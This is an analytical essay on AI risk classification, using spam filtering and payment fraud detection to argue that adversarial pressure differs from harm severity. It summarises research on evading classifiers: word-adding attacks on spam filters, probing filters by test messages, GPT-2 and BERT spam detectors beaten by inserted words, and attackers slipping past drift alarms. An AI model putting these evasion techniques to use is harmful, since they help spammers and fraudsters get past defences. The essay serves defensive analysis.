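# Why adversarial pressure should count separately from harm severity when classifying AI risk

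## How AI systems are sorted by risk, and what an attacker adds

An AI risk classification sorts AI systems into groups and attaches duties to each group. A company whose product falls in a strict group may have to test it before sale, keep records and put a person in charge of overseeing it, while a lenient group may carry no duties at all. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a credit-scoring system needs a conformity assessment (a formal check against the law's requirements), while an email spam filter carries no particular obligations, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

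That ordering follows harm severity, which is how bad the consequences are if a system fails, whatever the cause. Few people would dispute that a wrongly refused loan is worse than an unwanted advertisement. But spammers work every day to get past filters, and they change their messages when a filter starts to catch them. Adversarial pressure is how much effort, skill and repeated trying people put into making a system fail for their own ends. Whether a classification should record it separately from severity depends partly on what "risk" already includes.

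### Harm, severity and likelihood

Harm here means damage to people, their rights, their property or the environment. Engineers usually grade its severity in levels. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses four levels, from "catastrophic" (death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage) to "minor" (an injury or error with no long-term harm), and combines them with the frequency of each hazard into a single index. Frequency represents likelihood, the chance that the harm happens.

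The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the United States, *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The two quantities are usually multiplied, though neither text requires it. If a failure has probability *p* and does damage *d*, its expected damage is *p* × *d*, and a system's expected damage is the sum of those products over all possible failures.

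The product is convenient, but it can be the same for very different risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million euros and an even chance of losing two thousand both have an expected loss of one thousand, though a sensible owner would prepare for them quite differently. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* notes that a single expected value doesn't show how large the probability or the consequences are. An older definition, from Kaplan and Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), keeps the two separate by treating risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence.

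Attacks make failures more probable, so this scheme could in principle account for an attacker by raising *p*. But analysts often estimate *p* from past failures, which works only while future failures arise in much the same way.

### What a scheme can sort by

Some legislators classify AI systems by application domain, the area a system is meant for, such as credit, hiring or policing. The AI Act mostly takes this approach. Domain is easy to identify from a product's documentation, and it is a reasonable proxy for severity, since errors about loans or tumours tend to do more harm than errors in film recommendations.

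Sorting by capability means classifying a model by what it can do, regardless of where it is used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the version Google DeepMind uses. Researchers there define the level of ability at which misuse could cause severe harm, tie that level to a score on a set of test tasks, and prepare safeguards for models that reach it.

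Sorting AI systems by exposure to attackers would start with who gains when a system fails, how much they gain, and how easily they can try again. Capability thresholds come close to this because the harm in question is misuse, but they measure the model's capabilities rather than the effort people put into attacking it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may try much harder than a company's own red team (staff who attack the system to test it), so they recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

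### Drift, with and without an opponent

Systems can also get worse with no attacker anywhere near them. Drift is change over time in the data a deployed system receives, and a hospital that buys a new scanner can cause it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past cases from five British screening services. On images from an older model of scanner, the system flagged 6.3% of women for recall. On a newer model from the same manufacturer it flagged 10.9%. (Different women sat for the two machines, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap.)

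Something similar happened when the team ran the system alongside live screening at two London services. They had set the threshold for recall using data from 2016, and by 2023 it was too low. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. When the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to rank suspicious cases above healthy ones had not declined.

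Changes like this are routine. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, found seven models of machine among 498 British systems, and each model ran between two and seven versions of its workstation software. They also cite a software upgrade whose effect was hardly visible to the human eye but which made an AI recall about four times as many women, until someone reset the threshold.

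The repair can even be automatic. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a hospital changing scanners, then adjusted the AI's scores on the new machine until their distribution matched the old one. On the worst-affected scanner, this raised Youden's index, which combines the rates of cancers caught and healthy women cleared (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others it barely changed the index but restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The method needed only about 250 cases from the new scanner, and nobody had to label which were cancers.

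Undetected drift can still lead to missed tumours, and *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that warrants comprehensive re-validation. But once the hospital has reset the threshold, the images stay as they are until the next upgrade, which will not have been designed to evade the new threshold.

Inputs change differently when whoever supplies them wants the system to fail. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three differences. Only the malicious inputs shift, while the legitimate ones stay the same. The direction of the shift depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers probe it with trial inputs, see which ones it accepts, and build their next batch from those. Attackers also shift their inputs specifically to make that classifier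 fail. Because this adversarial drift is partly a response to the defence, a new defence leads to new drift.

Methods built for scanners can work badly against attackers. Matching score distributions assumes that the mix of cases behind the scores is roughly unchanged, and an attacker has every reason to change it. Sethi and Kantardzic add that attackers may try to evade the drift detector as well as the classifier, and that in the extreme case they imitate legitimate inputs so closely that retraining on the same features cannot separate the two. Their experiments used simulated attacks on existing datasets, so they show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it occurs in deployed systems.

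### The argument, step by step

The case for counting adversarial pressure separately has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems under attack degrade differently from systems that meet only accidents and ordinary change.
2. The severity of a system's failures does not predict how hard people attack it.
3. Severity and adversarial pressure call for different tests and different duties.
4. A classification with a single scale therefore loses information that regulators and makers need.

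The claim about degradation has good theoretical support. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker who controls the route to a fault can trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million uses. At a million uses a day, accidents would cause one failure a day, but an attacker could cause as many as they wanted, and the one-in-a-million estimate would not help predict how many. Finding out how much this matters in practice requires records of real systems over months or years, preferably with the damage from attackers separated from the degradation that would have happened anyway. Spam filtering, payment fraud detection and content moderation are the obvious places to look.

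Harm severity and adversarial pressure are probably somewhat correlated, because attackers seek gain and their gain often rises with the victim's loss. The argument for counting them separately requires only that enough systems have similar severity but very different pressure that a regulator who knew only the severity would often guess the pressure wrong. A few well-chosen examples show that such systems exist, but to show that they are common, people would have to rate many systems on both properties using criteria fixed beforehand.

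Here is one candidate for each combination.

| | Low adversarial pressure | High adversarial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | AI reading mammograms in a public screening programme | General-purpose model able to help a hacker attack a power grid |
| **Low severity** | Computer-controlled opponent in a single-player game | Email spam filter |

These are rough judgements, and the one about the spam filter is the least certain. Missing an advertisement is a nuisance, but missing a fraudulent invoice can empty a company's account. The severity of a failure can depend on who chooses it, which makes it hard to measure severity and adversarial pressure completely separately.

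An analogy from Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, is useful for thinking about tests and duties. A sender who worries about noise on the line adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it to see whether anything has changed. This catches random errors well, but it doesn't catch someone who alters the message and recalculates the checksum to match. To catch that person, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A more important message justifies spending more on either tool, but protecting it from deliberate tampering still requires the keyed code.

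Qi and colleagues put the same contrast mathematically. To reduce accidents, a developer picks the model settings *θ* that minimise the average loss over some fixed distribution of inputs *D*:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

To resist an attacker, the developer minimises the worst loss that any available attack *a* can inflict:

min over *θ* of max over *a* of *L*(*θ*, *a*).

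A thousand passed trials are decent evidence about the average case but poor evidence about the worst case, since one attack that works reliably is enough to undo a defence. Based on the same contrast, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce the risk drastically where there is no adversary, though this is a judgement by experienced engineers rather than a measurement.

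Counting adversarial pressure separately also protects work on accidents. Qi and colleagues warn that people preoccupied with determined attackers may throw out cheap safeguards that such attackers can bypass, even though those safeguards still prevent many ordinary accidents. They also concede that the line between hostile and innocent use is blurred, since some people provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. Pressure is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. The best evidence on whether different tests should lead to different legal duties would come from industries that have tried to regulate accidents and attacks side by side.

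A short list of tiers is useful because it leaves most things out, and the lost information matters only if it leads someone to require the wrong test or omit a necessary one. A defender of the single scale can also argue that a good analyst will already have accounted for the attacker when estimating likelihood. Terrorism risk analysts have debated this at length, and the answer depends largely on whether a probability can adequately describe an attacker who reacts to the defence.

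### Sorting risks is not sorting systems

Some recent taxonomies already separate intended from unintended harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), published by the auditing firm Eticas, puts attacks and deliberate misuse in one category and unintentional failures in another. The stated reason is that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats intent as a separate dimension. It pairs intentional risks with customer checks and stronger security, and unintentional risks with analysis of the causes of failure.

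The largest collection of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had passed 1,700 risks by 2026. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) code each risk by who causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. In the March 2025 version, which has 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, they coded 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and the rest as unclear or other. These percentages are shares of the risks listed in documents, so they don't measure how often such harms happen. "Intentional" is also broader than "adversarial", because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI's goal.

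One of Eticas's worked examples shows why the distinction is worth keeping. It uses published results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. Researchers had placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often it disclosed them. The model disclosed them 0% of the time with no prompting towards disclosure, 51% after one example of it giving an address away, and 84% after three. The kind of harm is the same in each case, and only the pressure varies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues refuse to average the three figures, because the average would hide how sharply disclosure rose under pressure. Yet they base their grade, an E, on the worst result alone, so a model that leaked 84% of the time without any such examples would also get an E.

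Even a taxonomy that kept every such detail would not be enough for a legislator, because it classifies risks, while a law has to classify systems. One system usually carries risks of both accident and attack. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking. A taxonomy can list the accident and the hijacking separately, but a regulator has to classify the car as a whole, and must judge how much hostile effort it is likely to attract before deciding what to require of its maker.

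## Spam filtering

Spam filters clearly face hostile effort. Spam, including scams and malware, made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, according to figures from the security company Kaspersky in The Standard's *Kaspersky Reports 15% Growth in Malicious Email Attacks in 2025* (2026). Spammers have been reworking their messages to get past filters for more than two decades. Researchers have documented a good deal of this, partly because spam is easy to collect and share, whereas banks rarely release their fraud records. Email is therefore a convenient first place to check whether systems under attack degrade differently from systems that face only ordinary change.

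### An arms race over wording

Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and simple filters caught it. According to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, filter makers then began scanning message bodies for telltale words, and spammers broke up those words with stray punctuation or with formatting code that readers never saw. Filter makers stripped out the code and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words, because by then many filters weighed all the words in a message instead of looking for a few bad ones. Fawcett, a Hewlett-Packard researcher writing in the early 2000s, expected spammers to eventually get around every new technique.

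But spam also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. The word "Nigeria" became a useful sign of spam only when a scam about Nigerian bank accounts came into fashion. In April 2003 a flood of messages advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The flood soon faded, and the words that identified it lost most of their value. The proportion of spam varies too. One user, whose figures Fawcett reproduces, saw it range from 32% to 90% of his daily mail within a month. A filter that was never updated in those years would have got worse even if no spammer had tried to beat it. Fawcett did not measure how much of the change came from fashion and how much from evasion (changing an input so that a classifier lets through what it should catch). Separating the two takes an experiment, and the best-known one used the standard filter of the time.

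### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter learns from old messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word, it compares how often the word turns up in spam with how often it turns up in legitimate mail. Suppose "refinance" appears in 8% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate messages. It is 20 times as common in spam, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the word adds 3.0 to a message's score. If "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail, it contributes −2.3. The filter adds up these contributions, along with a starting value for how common spam is overall:

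score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + sum over words of ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)).

The result is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, or its log-odds. If half of all mail is spam, the starting value is zero. A message whose only informative words are "refinance" and "meeting" then scores 0.7, which means the odds that it is spam are about two to one. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, although words tend to occur together.

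The filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave their filter one point for each correct decision and took off one point for each spam message it missed. For each legitimate message it blocked, they took off 10, 100 or 1,000 points in different tests. With the 10-point penalty, blocking a message earns more points on average than letting it through only when the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to one, and with the 1,000-point penalty, the odds have to be better than about 500 to one.

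### The spammer's side of the game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between two players. The defender wants the highest average score under the point system above. (The full model also charges the defender for each feature the filter measures, but for email that cost is negligible.) The spammer wants to maximise the average of

gain from delivery − *W*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the original message, *x*′ is the altered one, and *W* is the cost of changing one into the other. Changes have a cost because they make the message longer or weaken the sales pitch. A spammer who alters an advertisement until it no longer sells anything has wasted the effort.

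If a message scores 3.0 log-odds units over the threshold and each innocent word the spammer adds removes 0.4, the spammer needs eight words to get it through, since seven remove only 2.8. A word removes 0.4 if it is about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If delivery is worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word subtracts one, adding eight words leaves a net gain of 12. If delivery were worth only six, the spammer would do better to leave the message alone or try a less protected mail provider, an example of displacement.

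Real words differ in weight, and some changes cost more than others, so the general problem is to find the cheapest set of changes that crosses the threshold:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to their total reduction in log-odds ≥ the message's distance above the threshold.

Finding the exact answer can be very slow when there are many possible changes, but Dalvi and colleagues describe an approximation that took under five milliseconds per email in two of their three tests.

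In this model, the harm from a missed message and the spammer's reward for getting it through are separate parameters. In the experiments, the defender loses one point for each spam message missed, and the spammer gains 20 for each one delivered. The two scales aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that spammers gain more than recipients lose. The harm affects the spammer only indirectly, through the defender's threshold for blocking messages. Because a false alarm is much worse than a missed advertisement, the defender blocks only messages that are very likely to be spam, so the spammer doesn't have to change a message as much to get it through.

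### What adding a few words did

For the main experiment, Dalvi and colleagues used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. In one test, the simulated spammer could add words. In another, it could only replace words with synonyms. In both tests, the spammer lost one unit for each change and gained 20 units if the message was delivered, so it would make no more than 20 changes to a message.

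They built a second filter that allows for these changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as exactly that text, and adds their probabilities to its estimate for spam. Legitimate senders don't disguise their messages, so its estimate for legitimate mail stays the same. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed, out of 481.

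| | False-alarm penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain filter, unaltered spam** | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| **Plain filter, words added** | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| **Attacker-aware filter, words added** | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| **Plain filter, synonyms swapped** | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| **Attacker-aware filter, synonyms swapped** | 164 | 196 | 229 |

At the lowest penalty, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The attacker-aware filter missed only 93 under the same attack, and false alarms fell from two to none. Spam in this setting is rarely undisguised, so an undisguised message with a few suspicious words is probably legitimate. When the spammer used synonyms instead, the plain filter missed slightly fewer messages, but the attacker-aware filter still missed 164.

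Dalvi and colleagues also tested both filters without an attacker. They trained them on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection of 642 conference and job announcements and 789 spam messages. The results were only marginally worse than those of filters trained on the second collection. Switching collections therefore did little harm, while an opponent who could add 20 words to a message made the plain filter useless. This is only one pair of collections, and the waves of new scams that Fawcett describes suggest that spam can drift further, but the difference between the two results is very large.

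The recovery to 93 depends on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows every weight in the original filter. The spammer also assumes that the defender hasn't adjusted the filter. A spammer who suspected an adjustment would choose a different disguise. The collapse to 481 also depends on the spammer knowing the weights. It doesn't depend on the spammer's mistake about the filter, because in that case the defender hadn't adjusted it.

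### Finding the weights by experiment

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know a filter perfectly, and studied what they could learn by trial and error. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and a test account behind the filter. By sending altered messages to the account and seeing which ones arrive, the attacker can find a disguise that needs few changes without learning most of the filter's weights. For filters that add up yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, they proved that this method can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the size of the filter.

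They then attacked filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst case 50% more. Getting past the naive Bayes filter typically required changing 23 words. Finding those words took a median of 261,000 test messages when the attacker worked through a dictionary of 23,000 words, and 25,000 when the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words. In 16% of the runs against this filter, the attack could not start because changing words in the body of the starting messages did not reveal a useful weight for any word.

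Spammers can get past a filter with far fewer test messages if they are willing to add more words to their spam. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of innocent words that a spammer could reuse in any message. With about 3,000 test messages, they found a list from which 59 words would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. With about 62,000, they reduced that to 29 words. An attacker with no access to the filter could get the same result with 112 words, chosen by comparing old news articles with a public spam archive. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it.

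The other filter used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them differently. On ordinary mail, it missed 31% fewer spam messages than the first filter at the same rate of false alarms. But an attacker who sent about 69,000 test messages could get half of the blocked spam past it with just nine words. A static test, which uses a fixed set of inputs, would have favoured the filter that this attacker found easier to beat. Only an adaptive test, in which the attacker studies the system and changes approach, showed the weakness. The more accurate filter held up slightly better against attackers who couldn't send any test messages, so the ranking depends partly on the kind of access an attacker has.

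Whether a spammer would bother to test a filter this way depends on the reward. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for someone hoping to get ten million emails through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Two copies of the same filter can therefore face very different adversarial pressure, even if each missed message does the same harm. A regulator who considered only the filter's purpose and the severity of a miss would not see this difference.

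### Why retraining and drift alarms can fall short

One ordinary defence, retraining, worked for Lowd and Meek. Before retraining, the most effective word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. The researchers disguised the spam in 5,000 recent messages, added them to the training data with the correct labels, and gave them extra weight. On another 5,000 messages, both retrained filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked undisguised spam before the attack.

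That result suggests that attackers do not always call for special methods. Frequent retraining was enough, provided that labelled examples of the current attack were available. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining on a fixed schedule, with whatever labels are available, may not meet that condition.

Retraining can also bring old weaknesses back. When Dalvi and colleagues ran their game for repeated rounds, the two sides never settled into a stable position. The simulated spammer added whichever words currently looked most innocent. After the filter was retrained on spam containing those words, they stopped helping, and the spammer switched to others. Once the old words had disappeared from spam, the next filter learned to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The defender's score alternated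 between two values. The attacker-aware filter still did much better than the plain one in every round, although the simulated spammer unrealistically treated each new filter as plain naive Bayes.

The Ling-Spam attack has all three characteristics of adversarial drift that Sethi and Kantardzic list. The spammer changed only the malicious messages, chose words by the deployed filter's weights, and did so to get past that filter. Sethi and Kantardzic focus mainly on the next stage, when the defender has to detect that something is wrong.

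The most direct drift alarm compares a classifier's decisions with the truth, which requires people to label a steady stream of inputs. Labeling is slow and expensive, and for payment fraud the delay is itself a problem. Other alarms need no labels and check whether incoming data looks statistically different from the training data. Those also go off for harmless changes, and people stop trusting them. Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier designed an alarm that watches only the cases the classifier decides with low confidence, expecting damaging changes to show up there. They concede that an attacker can avoid it. Someone who has probed the classifier for long enough can send inputs that it accepts with high confidence, so the number of uncertain cases never rises.

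One defense is to hide some of the evidence from the attacker. Suppose every legitimate message has two features, A and B, and every malicious message has neither. If the classifier requires both, an attacker who probes it learns to include both, and the resulting messages look exactly like legitimate ones. If the classifier checks only A, it accepts any message with A, with or without B, so probing it cannot reveal that B matters. Some attacks will then have A but not B. A second, hidden model that checks B will reject these messages while the first accepts them, and a rise in such disagreements triggers an alarm.

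In simulated attacks, this arrangement detected the drift and recovered quickly while using labels for less than 6% of the data on average. However, the visible classifier may be slightly easier to fool. Someone worried only about accidental drift would have no reason to withhold useful features from the main classifier. Here an opponent changes how the system is designed, as well as how often someone has to update it.

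### Gmail, and spam written by AI

Large mail providers have moved on from naive Bayes, but spammers still use some of the old tricks. When Google added a new component, RETVec, to Gmail's spam filter in 2023, it listed lookalike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing among the methods spammers used. RETVec converts text into numbers for a neural network, and its designers built it to handle typos and deliberate misspellings. Compared with the previous version, the filter's spam detection rate rose by 38%, false alarms fell by 19.4%, and its use of Google's specialised AI chips fell by 83%. The first two figures are relative, so they don't show how much spam still got through. The results do suggest that a defender can gain a lot by designing for manipulation in advance, without more false alarms or computing power.

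A newer type of model doesn't remove the weakness by itself. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, both classified about 99% of a collection of company emails correctly, yet adding certain words to spam could stop them from flagging any of it. Attackers can also target other parts of a mail system. In October 2025, researchers showed that small changes to a malicious file could mislead the model that directs files to Gmail's malware detectors, and Google has since deployed a defence.

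Spammers also use language models. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study which found that AI was writing just over half of spam by April 2025. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda trained detectors to recognise AI-written text. They measured the detectors' false alarms on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which were presumably written by people. The study covered only emails that Barracuda had caught, so AI's share of the spam that gets past filters could be higher or lower.

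According to the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency's outlook for 2026, as summarised in Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns*, 82.6% of emails with malicious links contain AI-made text, video or voice. This figure is more recent and larger than the previous one, but the two cover different kinds of email and content, so the difference between them isn't a growth rate.

How spammers use AI matters more here than how many of them use it. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-written messages had fewer grammatical errors and a more formal style than messages written by people, but were no more urgent in tone. The company concludes that attackers were mostly using AI to improve their English rather than to change tactics. The researchers also found batches of messages that differed only slightly in wording, and took this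 as a sign that attackers were testing which versions got past defences and drew more clicks. If they are right, spammers are running a rough version of the experiments that Lowd and Meek described twenty years earlier, with AI writing the variants.

In the 2004 game's terms, a language model lowers the cost of changing a message and may also raise the gain from delivery. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which a program looked up personal information about each participant online and wrote them a tailored email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and the personalisation cost very little. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automating such tailored fraud makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. An increase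 that large could considerably raise the pressure on a filter even if the harm from each successful message stayed the same.

The same research found that AI is good at detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But this was a static test. The plain naive Bayes filter from 2004 classified 96.7% of Ling-Spam correctly before anyone attacked it, though that was very likely an easier task, and its accuracy did not indicate how 20 added words would affect it.

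### Small losses, steady pressure

Despite all this effort, a single missed spam email usually does little harm. Fawcett describes the result as "slight irritation", and Dalvi and colleagues set their penalties on the view that losing a legitimate email is far worse than receiving an unwanted one. This fits the AI Act's light treatment of spam filters. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, doesn't yet see the rise of AI-written spam as a reason for alarm, provided the spam remains text-based.

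Spammers keep trying because sending a message costs so little that they can accept a tiny success rate. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign in which criminals posed as company executives and sent more than a million emails, with signs of AI assistance, asking for payments of nearly $50,000. Suppose that filters had stopped 99% of a million such messages and that one of the 10,000 remaining recipients had paid. The average loss per missed message would be about five dollars, and the other 9,999 recipients would have lost a few seconds. The criminals would have nearly $50,000, which could pay for many more messages to test the filters.

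## Payment fraud detection

A fraudulent payment that a bank misses costs somebody money, unlike most missed spam, and banks record the losses. Criminals stole £659.5 million through payment fraud in the United Kingdom in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the trade association UK Finance, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the value of payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025).

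These totals cover both payments that criminals make with another person's card or account and payments that they persuade the account holder to make. Researchers have studied card fraud closely. One complication, which matters less for spam, is that a bank may not find out for weeks that it let a fraud through.

### From purchase to retraining

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a working system modelled on the one their industrial partner used. It handles a payment roughly like this:

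1. A customer puts a card in a terminal or types its details into a website. Within milliseconds, the system checks the PIN (if there is one), the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent, such as an online payment to an unsecured website. These rules have to be quick and very rarely wrong. Any payment that passes them goes through.
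3. The system compares the payment with the cardholder's history and gives it a fraud score. Some scores come from rules that investigators write. A purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95. Others come from a model trained on past transactions.
4. Investigators take the highest-scoring payments, phone the cardholders and label each payment as genuine or fraudulent. If it was fraudulent, they block the card.
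5. Cardholders who notice a payment they never made dispute it, often after a substantial delay.
6. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, perhaps a month, the system counts it as genuine.
7. At the end of each day, the system retrains the model on the labels it has so far.

The model scores a payment only after the bank has authorised it, so a correct alert comes too late to stop that payment but protects the card from the next one.

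Fraud is also rare. About 0.2% of the online purchases that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied were fraudulent. If a bank handles 100,000 purchases a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the genuine purchases, the model produces 180 correct alerts and 998 false ones. Investigators with time for 100 checks would find about 15 frauds if they picked alerts at random, so they start with the alerts the model scored highest.

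Checking the highest-scoring payments first makes sense for catching today's frauds, but it means investigators mostly label the kinds of payment the model already scores as risky. When a criminal finds a kind of purchase that scores low, no investigator phones the cardholder. Unless the cardholder complains, the fraud enters the training data as a genuine purchase. Checking some less suspicious payments would give the model more informative labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to do this, though, because each extra check would leave a payment that is more likely to be fraudulent unchecked.

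### What a delay can cost

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who chooses an attack *v* and receives

*R*(*v*) if the defender misses the attack, and *R*(*v*) − *c* if the defender detects it.

Here *R*(*v*) is the reward from the attack and *c* is what the attacker loses by being caught, mainly future opportunities. The attacker keeps the reward even if caught, because detection often comes after the attack has succeeded. For example, someone who orders a phone with a stolen card number may receive it before the cardholder reads the statement.

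Suppose a gang finds a kind of purchase that the model scores as ordinary, and tries it on 200 stolen cards a day. The average loss in a British remote purchase fraud (one committed online, by phone or by post) was £132 in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). At that average, the gang takes £26,400 a day. If the model needs 30 days to receive enough complaints and learn the pattern, the loss is £792,000. With a seven-day delay it would be £184,800. In general,

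loss during the delay = frauds per day × average loss × days until the model learns.

A payment fraud gang controls how many frauds it commits per day. If it finds a gap in the detection system, it can go from 200 cards a day to 1,000, and can move on when complaints start to arrive. By contrast, a hospital's screening AI may misread some images after a scanner upgrade, but nobody responds by sending it more of those images.

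Now suppose the retrained model catches 90% of these purchases and the gang switches to a new method every 40 days. Each method goes undetected for the first 30 days, then fails 90% of the time for the last ten. If the gang makes the same number of attempts every day, the bank stops only 22.5% of them over the cycle, although a static test on old, fully labelled data would show a 90% detection rate.

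The example understates how quickly a bank can respond. Some complaints arrive from the start, and investigators who recognise a pattern can write a rule to block it without waiting for the model to learn it.

The bank can also make gaps harder to find. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the best defence uses a threshold that varies at random and depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. If a bank checked every unusual payment above £500, criminals would settle on £499, but if the threshold were unpredictable, they couldn't be sure that any amount would avoid a check. Like Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden features, this defence is useful mainly against an opponent.

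### Evidence from 75 million purchases

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of training the model on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, made in 2013 and in 2014–2015. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. Their main measure was precision, the share of the 100 cards checked each day that criminals had used.

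In a test of how the delay affected detection, a model trained on purchases at least a week old was less precise than an idealised one that had correct labels for all the most recent purchases. Their training data covered periods of similar length, eight days and seven. Purchases had evidently changed enough within a week or so to make old examples less useful.

In another test, the researchers joined purchases from two separate months to create an abrupt change, and repeated this for ten pairs of months. The precision of the model trained on week-old labels fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second. When they averaged its estimates with those of a second model, trained only on the investigators' recent labels, precision fell by only 7.7%. Both the first model and the combination were more precise in months with more fraud. Less fraud in the second month could therefore explain part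 of each fall, so the difference between the two falls is better evidence than either one.

The combined model's precision improved when the team raised the delay to 15 days but also gave the model 30 days of investigators' labels instead of 15. Precision also rose when investigators could check more cards each day, after the team adjusted for days with few frauds to find. A bank may therefore be able to make up for late complaints by hiring more investigators.

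These results come from real transactions, so they tell us more about deployed systems than the simulated attacks on spam filters do. But they don't show how much of the decline came from criminals. Cardholders also change their habits, such as when they shop more and differently during holidays, and the experiments measured both kinds of change together. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a practical need for methods that tell the gradual drift caused by fraudsters from the sudden drift caused by changes to a shopping platform. It also notes that old tricks come back, as in the repeated spam game, because fraudsters occasionally retry them to see whether the detector still catches them.

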